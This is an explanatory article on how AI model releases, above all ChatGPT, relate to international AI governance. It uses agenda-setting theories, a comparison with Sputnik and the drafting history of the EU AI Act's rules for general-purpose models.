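# How major AI model releases shape international governance agendas and institutions

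## What is a model release, and what AI governance existed before ChatGPT?

A model release makes an AI model available to people outside the company that developed it. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, several releases have come shortly before international summits, redrafted laws, advisory bodies and government testing institutes. This timing does not prove that the releases caused them. Before ChatGPT, governments had already written principles for AI, proposed AI legislation and founded an international AI body, and any estimate of what a release changed has to start from that earlier work.

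Most of the models in question are large language models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes a string of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", each roughly three quarters of an English word.) Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what the function does, and developers set them in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. During post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the model answers requests well and refuses some harmful ones.

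Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to go through someone who has both. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be used in many products. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

### Public, open-weight and restricted releases

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access that developers can give to a model, from fully closed to fully open. For a government, the six reduce fairly well to three, because it cares about whether it can examine the model, use it, or have somebody switch it off.

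In a public release, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and lets anyone use the model as a product or through an interface that other software can call (an API). Officials can try the model on the same day as everyone else, and can see its answers but not its weights or training data. The company can still change or withdraw the model, so a government with legal authority over the company can order it to do so.

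An open-weight release removes that control, because the developer publishes the weights and others run and alter the model on their own computers. Government experts can then examine the model's internals without asking the developer's permission or being watched. So can everyone else, including people who want to remove the safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. A government can regulate publication beforehand or punish particular uses afterwards, but it has few options in between. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of precautions for developers, therefore recommends offering the model through an API first, looking for dangerous capabilities, and publishing the weights only when confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

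A restricted release goes only to selected users, whom the company picks or a government requests. These may include outside auditors or "red-teamers", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists both as examples of people who can have access before the general public. Developers have the most control over this kind of release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work by Toby Shevlane on "structured access", in which a controlled interface lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke their access. A government with restricted access may be able to study a model well before the public can, while one without it depends on the company's own account or on what allies choose to share.

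A model can move from one kind of release to another, and the developer usually decides when. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticizes earlier schemes because they all treat access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and it proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead. Solaiman identifies an underlying tension between mitigating risk and concentrating power. A closed model is harder to misuse, but it leaves more power with the developer that closed it. In November 2022, neither American nor European law gave a regulator a say in how developers released their models.

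### Agendas, institutions and the force of law

A governance agenda is the set of problems that governments and international bodies are giving serious attention at a given time. An institution is a body with members, staff and a mandate. AI can be on the agenda without having an institution of its own. For years before ChatGPT, diplomats discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty much older than the current AI boom. Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they struggled to agree on anything. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of governments launched in 2020, was an institution with member states, a secretariat and working groups. Natorski finds throughout the field that states have both added AI to the work of older organisations and created new frameworks for AI alone.

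Governance agendas can change faster than institutions, which matters for judging cause and effect. Ministers can take up a new subject within days, but a new institution needs a budget, a legal basis and usually some agreement about who runs it. When one appears a few weeks after a model release, somebody had probably drafted the plan before the release.

Soft law consists of declarations, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty. For example, a government that ignores the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, risks some embarrassment. Binding law carries legal penalties, such as the fines companies face for breaking the EU AI Act, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. In 2022 the Act was still a draft.

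Soft law is not binding, but it can supply the wording for later agreements. When the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, they stated explicitly that it built on the OECD Principles (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024, *Securing the Future of GenAI*).

### What was in place in November 2022

Five international efforts made up most of the landscape.

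| Effort | Date | Legal force | Position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | Soft law | Dozens of countries had adopted them |
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | None; a forum for research and advice | Active, publishing reports |
| EU AI Act | Proposal of April 2021 | Binding once adopted | Still in the legislative process |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Soft law | All 193 member states had adopted it |
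| Council of Europe convention on AI | Preparatory work from 2019 | Binding on states that ratify | States were still negotiating the text |

UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its figure of 193 excludes the United States, which was not a member in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States did not adopt the Recommendation when it rejoined in July 2023. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and did not finish its convention until 2024.

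Some national governments had gone further. China adopted binding rules for online recommendation systems in 2021 and for AI-generated deepfakes in 2022, and Christodorescu and colleagues call it an often overlooked first mover. In the United States, the White House had just published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls ChatGPT's release a "watershed" that set off a "tsunami" of policy initiatives. That is more accurate about how many governments became involved than about when AI policy began, since the paper also says that a few governments had been following AI for about a decade.

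These early efforts focused on fairly similar problems. Natorski reports a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines, by Anna Jobin and co-authors, which found five recurring principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The survey also found large differences in how the guidelines interpreted each principle and proposed to apply it. The typical concern was a system that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as a hiring tool that disadvantages women or a camera network that identifies passers-by.

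The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned that worry into a legal structure that sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Most other uses would face light duties or none. This method works well for a tool with one job but badly for a general-purpose model, which has no particular use when it leaves the developer and may later end up in a homework helper or in software that screens job applicants. The proposal contained no separate rules for such models. Legislators had begun to discuss this gap before ChatGPT and then had to fill it in a hurry.

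Severe misuse and loss of control received even less attention. Christodorescu and colleagues show this by comparing the earlier agreements with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Nearly every general concern in the Declaration, from human rights and fairness to privacy and human oversight, had already appeared in texts such as the OECD Principles, except for manipulated or deceptive generated content. The Declaration also singled out highly capable general-purpose models, because people might use them to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and developers might not understand or control them well enough. The comparison comes from the report of a workshop that Google organised with two universities. It is based on reading the main texts rather than a systematic count, but the texts are short and the difference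 is clear.

Safety was already part of AI governance before 2023. The OECD Principles stated that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, but safety had mostly meant that a given system should work reliably in its given job. The talks on autonomous weapons concerned lethal harm, but only from purpose-built military systems. In November 2022, no public body had the main task of testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities before their release.

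### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI, already a leading developer, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. It at first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. Researchers and journalists argued about this decision for months. OpenAI released larger versions in steps, and in November 2019 it published the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). No summit followed, and no international body opened a workstream on language models in response.

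GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), an article on the HISTORY channel's website. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI offered it through an API, and developers had to apply for access until late 2021. Intergovernmental reaction was again slight.

Neither the OECD's AI Principles nor the Global Partnership on AI was a response to a language model, though their timing could suggest it. The OECD adopted its Principles three months after the GPT-2 announcement, and the Global Partnership began work in the same month that OpenAI opened its GPT-3 interface. But the OECD's expert group had been meeting since 2018, and France and Canada had announced their plan for what became the Global Partnership that same year. Timing alone is therefore not enough to attribute a governance initiative to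 a model release.

Capability alone does not explain the political reaction to ChatGPT after November 2022. It probably played a part, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have been too weak to worry ministers. But OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that it had built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. Most of the underlying ability had therefore existed for the better part of a year without any political effect.

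### The launch of ChatGPT

Between early 2022 and ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI added further post-training and a new web interface. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, and adjusted the chatbot to give answers that scored highly. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot could handle follow-up questions, admit mistakes and decline some requests, and anyone could use it for free.

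OpenAI released ChatGPT modestly, as a "research preview", on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, which contained nothing addressed to governments, the company warned that the system sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said it released the system to collect feedback, and users who reported problems could enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits.

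The best figures on ChatGPT's growth after launch come from OpenAI's internal records, which were analysed by Chatterji and colleagues, several of them OpenAI staff. ChatGPT had more than one million registered users by 5 December, five days after launch. It had more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, nearly a tenth of the world's adults. These counts somewhat overstate the number of people, because one person may hold two accounts.

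*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters report, gave a better-known figure, an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Later accounts often repeat this estimate as fact. The UBS note drew on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and counted monthly users, a looser measure than the weekly one in OpenAI's records. Many people in early 2023 may have tried the chatbot once and not come back the next week, so the two sets of figures are compatible, and the weekly count is the safer guide to habitual use.

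CTV News reported at the end of July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users. By early December, the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, more than 100 million of them paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney.

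## How does a technical event become a government priority?

Most government work gets little attention from presidents and parliaments. Specialists in ministries work with companies and outside experts to adjust the rules on subjects such as pesticides and air travel year after year. Thousands of these subjects can progress at once, but leaders and legislatures can take up only a few at a time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) observe in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that major changes tend to come when a subject moves from specialists to leaders and legislatures. Before November 2022, AI was mostly a subject for specialists, such as the OECD's expert group and the European Commission officials who drafted the AI Act.

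Political scientists have four well-known theories of how a subject gets onto the government's agenda. The theories are based mainly on American cases such as oil spills, nuclear power and pollution, and lead to rather different expectations about a model release.

### Kingdon: problems, solutions and politics

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three parallel "streams" of activity. In the problem stream, statistics, reports on existing programmes and sudden events compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021) that the politics stream includes party majorities, interest groups and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

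When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. A policy entrepreneur, a person or group with a prepared proposal, can then attach it to the problem. Preparation matters a great deal because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to develop a solution from scratch, and most windows close unused.

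On this theory, a model release can present governments with a problem, but it cannot provide the bill or the majority needed to pass a law. This implies that governments will act soonest where a draft already exists, and that the measures they adopt will resemble proposals made before the release. Two countries whose citizens use the same chatbot may also react quite differently because their politics differ. A large new institution created within weeks, with no forerunner, would count against the theory. Short of that, Kingdon's framework is hard to refute, since almost any law looks in hindsight like a meeting of three streams.

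### Does ChatGPT fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event?

Kingdon thought that most problems "need a little push" before people in government notice them. He called this push a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland wanted something he could measure, so in 1997 he narrowed the term. Under his definition, as quoted by DeLeo and colleagues (including Birkland), the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on one area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw.

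*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it.

ChatGPT's release surprised nearly everyone outside the AI field. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of general-purpose AI systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Specialists who had used GPT-3 had less reason to be surprised, and OpenAI had no reason to be, since it chose the release date.

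Rarity is harder to judge. Developers released language models before ChatGPT and have released many since. ChatGPT was rare in the size of its audience, but counting that as rarity is partly circular, because a focusing event is supposed to explain public attention. Later releases are harder to call rare, because new frontier models now appear every few months.

ChatGPT was not a disaster, so it meets the harm criterion only under the weaker wording, which covers events that reveal possible harm. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) describes schools that hurried to change their rules to stop students from cheating with the chatbot, and companies that rewrote workplace policies to keep confidential data out of it. These problems were real but modest compared with the damage from an earthquake.

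ChatGPT only partly meets the requirement of concentrated harm. Some of the possible harm fell on identifiable groups, such as teachers and professional writers, but the severe dangers that governments singled out at Bletchley a year after its release do not threaten any particular place or profession.

ChatGPT's release meets the last requirement better than most disasters do. Ministers learn of an oil spill from officials or, like everyone else, from the news. With ChatGPT, they could also try it themselves on the same web page as their voters. This resembles the personal experience that Kingdon mentioned and Birkland left out.

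ChatGPT is thus a borderline case. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even the COVID-19 pandemic, a much larger event, did not meet the classic definition, although by early 2021 it had killed more than two million people and taken over the agendas of Congress and the American media. The pandemic had developed over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area.

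A disaster usually exposes a failure, which suggests a remedy. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. After ChatGPT's release, officials had no such failure to investigate and had to argue about what might go wrong in future. Birkland's theory would predict a large surge of attention and much competition over what the event meant, but a weaker push for any particular reform.

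*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) extends the concept to product launches and portrays ChatGPT's as a carefully staged spectacle. That description fits an Apple keynote better than OpenAI's modest "research preview", for which users produced most of the spectacle by posting the chatbot's answers. Still, the launch differed from an earthquake in that someone at OpenAI decided when it would happen and who could take part.

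### Baumgartner and Jones: long calm and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy in many fields barely moves for decades and then changes a great deal in a few years. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, starts from a "policy monopoly", a small community that controls a subject, helped by institutions that keep outsiders away and by a favourable public image. Negative feedback ordinarily keeps policy roughly where it was. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) compares this process to a thermostat, because pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other.

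Under positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. Politicians talk about a subject because the public is worried, the public worries more because politicians are talking, and legislators and agencies with no previous interest in it decide they should have a say. A modest event can then have large consequences. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* uses the example of a sandpile, on which grains fall one at a time until one starts a landslide. The size of the last grain is a very poor guide to the size of the landslide.

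Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism, either of which can put a technology on the agenda. In a wave of enthusiasm, governments tend to build institutions that favour the industry, while a wave of criticism gives opponents the chance to break those institutions up. Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In 1955 many Americans expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and twenty years later they thought it dangerous.

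Applied to AI, the theory predicts long periods in which even impressive releases change little, followed by a burst in which many governments act within months. Governments' near silence after GPT-2 and GPT-3 fits this prediction well. The theory also emphasises a model's public image. Officials who see a new model as a danger are likely to discuss testing and limits, while officials who see the same model as a sign that a rival country is ahead are more likely to discuss subsidies and data centres.

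One part of the theory fits AI less well. In 2022 AI had no policy monopoly like nuclear power's, with a settled agency and decades of protective rules, so a burst of attention had less to break up. The theory also explains why changes come in clusters but doesn't predict which release will start one.

### Downs: interest fades, but institutions tend to stay

*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), describes how public attention to a problem rises and then fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that a solution is near. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, frightened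 or bored, and another issue usually takes its place. In the last stage, the problem receives only occasional attention.

Downs thought that only some issues go through the cycle. These usually harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and have no exciting qualities or have lost them. The first two conditions fit the problems of biased hiring tools and displaced illustrators fairly well, since many other people find AI useful. The third is doubtful because every striking new model creates fresh excitement, so a series of releases may restart the cycle before it has finished.

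His most useful prediction for AI is that new agencies and programmes that governments create at the height of public interest almost always survive its decline, and often continue to have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which led the American "War on Poverty" and still existed when he wrote. The federal government replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981.

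*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on the whole American federal government. It recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by subject and decade. Almost every subject had a clear peak. In five fields that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, so government did not return to its earlier lack of interest. Much of the later activity was replacement. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 76 percent of the changes in the 1940s, after a wave of new bodies in the 1930s. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will rename, merge and redirect the bodies they founded in a hurry more often than they close them outright.

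Peters and Hogwood also compared the organisations with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve subjects, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. The link was weaker for wholly new organisations, whose numbers peaked before public concern in three of the twelve subjects (economic policy, housing and social welfare). Decades are far too coarse a unit for judging the effects of a chatbot, but the result shows that governments sometimes create institutions before the public becomes alarmed.

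### Sputnik, from the first satellite to a treaty

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It weighed about 84 kilograms and did little except send out radio beeps that amateurs in many countries could pick up. It hurt nobody, and specialists had expected such a launch. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that began in July 1957.

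Less than six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet news agency reported a successful test of an intercontinental missile, the same basic rocket that would carry the satellite. The missile test was more serious in military terms, but it caused much less public alarm than Sputnik, which people could hear for themselves. Similarly, GPT-3.5 had the capability before ChatGPT was released, but the political response followed ChatGPT, which let ordinary people experience that capability.

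Five days after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions. Later events kept attention on the subject. The Soviet Union sent up a dog in a second satellite on 3 November, and an American Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press on 6 December. DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that single events seldom open a policy window and that experience usually has to accumulate. The events of autumn 1957 support this finding, though the experience accumulated in only weeks.

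| Step | Date | Time after Sputnik 1 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly calls for study of an inspection system for objects sent into space | 14 November 1957 | 6 weeks |
| Senate hearings open under Lyndon Johnson | 25 November 1957 | 7 weeks |
| Eisenhower signs the law that creates NASA | 29 July 1958 | 10 months |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 1 year |
| UN creates a temporary committee on outer space | 13 December 1958 | 14 months |
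| UN makes the committee permanent | 12 December 1959 | 2 years |
| General Assembly adopts a declaration of legal principles | 13 December 1963 | 6 years |
| States begin to sign the Outer Space Treaty | 27 January 1967 | 9 years |

The quick steps used an existing agency and an existing proposal, so Kingdon's point about prepared solutions holds for both. NASA took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, with its laboratories and around 8,000 employees. At the UN, the United States had proposed international controls on objects sent through outer space in January 1957, nine months before Sputnik.

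The steps that required rivals to agree were slow. The Soviet Union refused to sit on the temporary committee over its membership, and such disputes kept the permanent committee from meeting until November 1961. States agreed on a treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 had shown that they could reach a bargain. One satellite was enough to start a national agency within a year, but binding international law took most of a decade and also depended on these later events.

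### A test for cause and effect

Sputnik's history suggests four checks on any claim that a release caused a change in governance. The first is whether officials began planning the change after the release. A summit held three months after a model launch is little evidence that the launch caused it if the host had started planning before the launch.

The content of a measure is a better guide to whether a release influenced it. If it did, the measure should address something that the release introduced or made visible and that earlier drafts left out. Where drafts exist from before and after the release, one can compare them line by line. For example, the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models, can be compared with later versions.

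Officials also give reasons in preambles, explanatory notes and minutes. These are useful but need some caution, because a politician may mention a famous chatbot to make an old plan sound urgent, and lawyers often avoid product names even when everyone involved has one product in mind.

Finally, something else may explain the government's priority: other releases, accidents, elections, lobbying, competition between countries, or plans that were going ahead anyway. Judging the release's effect means estimating what would probably have happened without it. A country or field that the release did not affect sometimes gives a rough comparison.

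The results for Sputnik differ sharply between the agency and the treaty.

| Check | NASA, 1958 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Law signed within ten months | Nine years, with several steps between |
| Content | A civilian agency for space flight, which the United States had lacked | Bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, neither of which Sputnik involved |
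| Stated reasons | Eisenhower's message to Congress cites the satellites already in orbit | The preamble mentions "man's entry into outer space" and UN resolutions of 1963 |
| Rival causes | An existing aeronautics agency and satellite programme; the Vanguard failure | The missile crisis, the test ban and the race to the Moon |

Sputnik very probably caused the United States to create NASA when it did, although the older agency shaped the result. Sputnik was closer to a precondition for the treaty. Causation can also be a matter of degree, since a release may bring forward a plan that would have succeeded later, or change only one chapter of a law. Later sections apply the four checks to the main AI releases.

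### What researchers have counted

Several groups have tried to measure how attention to AI changed around the release of ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looked at opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers. An archive search found 318 pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. Many did so only in passing, and three researchers read and classified the 74 that were really about it.

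The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023. Across the whole period, academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while the other 4 had authors from both companies and universities. Risk was central to 42 pieces: 31 concerned near-term problems, such as unreliable facial recognition, and 11 concerned long-term or existential ones. No politician wrote about long-term risk, but the published breakdown by risk accounts for only 12 of the 14 pieces by politicians, so the finer figures are a little uncertain. The sample is also small enough for one author to affect the results, as one mathematician wrote four of the long-term pieces.

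Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate, and note that Swedish voters had followed the parties on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. In Kingdon's terms, it was mostly professors who defined the problem. However, the study covers only opinion pages, where editors choose the authors. Swedish politicians also had a particular reason to be quiet, because the main AI law that would bind their country was being negotiated in Brussels.

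Rauchfleisch and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from the launch on 30 November 2022 until 1 February 2023. They estimated each user's occupation and country and classified the attitude of each tweet. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and approve of ChatGPT, while people in writing jobs tended to join later and be more sceptical. Users from more individualistic countries were more negative, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

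The conversation became more critical overall during those two months, mainly because sceptics joined it and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. An official who followed only the average could easily have concluded that users were losing faith. Twitter's users are not representative of any public. The data also end before the open letters of spring 2023, so the study describes the first reaction and cannot show how governments interpreted it.

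*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at government. It combines automated text analysis with close reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed the risks of general-purpose AI. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and risks that arise because so many people use the same systems. These subjects are broader than the complaints about false answers and cheating of the first months. But the study is built around two overlapping events, the spread of such systems after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act, so it is difficult to attribute the change in language to either alone.

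The longest data series on parliaments comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. Its 2023 edition found that mentions of AI in the legislative records of 81 countries grew almost 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period, so it can explain hardly any of this growth. The 2024 edition reported an increase from 1,247 mentions in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, or about three quarters. The 2025 edition, covering 75 countries, put the 2023 figure at 1,557 and the 2024 figure at 1,889, a rise of 21.3 percent. Because the two editions' figures for 2023 differ by more than 600 mentions, the direction of change is more reliable than the totals. ChatGPT probably sped up an increase that was already well under way.

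### Why more attention does not mean new policy

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats agenda setting and adoption as separate phases. An issue can have every minister's attention, but adoption happens only when a government chooses one of several competing ideas and formally makes it policy. Counting mentions can't distinguish the two phases, because a speech for regulation, a speech against it and a passing joke all count equally.

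Sometimes attention even hinders legislation. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the news but seldom lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive subjects, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other. They also warn that a law passed after an event may do little more than increase funding for existing programmes.

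Policy activity can also drive news coverage, as when journalists write about AI because a parliament has scheduled a vote on it. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research by Xian and co-authors, who found that news coverage of generative AI jumped with major technical advances and also with policy debates. So when coverage and legislation rise together, either could have caused the other.

In the United States in the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose at about the same time, in a period of rising crime and serious urban unrest. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify which of the three was the main cause. They can be confident that policy changed, because Congress passed a major crime law in 1968 and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. For AI, the equivalent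 evidence is in legal texts, budgets, staff numbers and the powers of new bodies.

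## How did ChatGPT change rules that were already being written?

The EU AI Act offers the best evidence of ChatGPT's effect on law, because legislators wrote several drafts both before and after the launch. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments meet, each adopt their own version and then negotiate a common text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the country holding this "presidency" drafts the Council's compromise texts.

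### The AI Act before the launch

The Commission's April 2021 proposal tied most duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider specifies in instructions and sales material. A language model offered for any use had no such purpose. The duties for high-risk uses would fall on whichever company turned the model into, say, a hiring tool, even if it knew very little about how the developer had trained the model.

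Outside groups noticed the problem within months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and others raised it in the public consultation of August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Risto Uuk is the institute's head of European policy, so he is crediting his own employer, but the Council's drafts confirm that the issue came up early.

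Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2021 and wrote the first compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Its new Article 52a exempted developers who only released a general-purpose system. Anyone who then marketed the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, would count as the provider and take on the obligations. Uuk calls this draft the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, although the treatment it proposed was an exemption. The draft also shows that officials knew about generative AI a year before ChatGPT, because one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) mentions "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images.

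After France took over the presidency, it reversed the policy in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted the exemption to balance duties better between the developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build on them. It defined these systems by their functions, including question answering and translation, so it would have covered ChatGPT. If others might use a system for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and security. The draft left out human oversight and automatic record-keeping, presumably because these depend on the final product.

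The French draft also had two large exceptions. It exempted small and medium-sized companies from all of these duties, and it exempted any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided the developer did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

In the second half of 2022, the Czech presidency kept this structure but postponed its effect. The high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to consult, assess the likely impact and write an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation over which national governments keep considerable control. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the general-purpose provisions did not change after the Czech draft of late September.

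National ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022, according to the covering note of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December. The release therefore had no influence on the Council's rules for general-purpose AI. Those rules are a fairly good guide to what national governments wanted before the chatbot became famous.

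### Parliament's foundation models and the December deal

When the ambassadors met, Parliament's committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted in May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the meantime, its negotiators had written separate rules for "foundation models". Stanford University researchers had introduced the term in 2021, so Parliament, too, was using an idea that predated ChatGPT.

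A working text of 14 April 2023, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), called a foundation model an "AI system". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition as it stood at the committee vote, by which time it had changed to an "AI model". A system is a finished product with uses to regulate, and a model is a component of it, so the new rules could apply before anyone had built a product.

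The April text also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", though it gave no number. Three weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Several of Parliament's negotiators answered that letter publicly in April and promised rules designed for foundation models.

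Parliament's June position required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They also had to check their training data, test the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These requirements applied even if nobody used the model for a high-risk purpose. Gstrein and colleagues describe the June position as the first version of the Act to take full account of general-purpose AI.

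Parliament and the Council then had to merge two different designs, and in November 2023 the negotiations nearly broke down. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and face no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, as the Commission had originally proposed in 2021. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

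On 28 November, Spain, which by then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, offered a compromise in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All developers of general-purpose models would have limited duties, and those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have more. They could show compliance by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise them. Under the draft, a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

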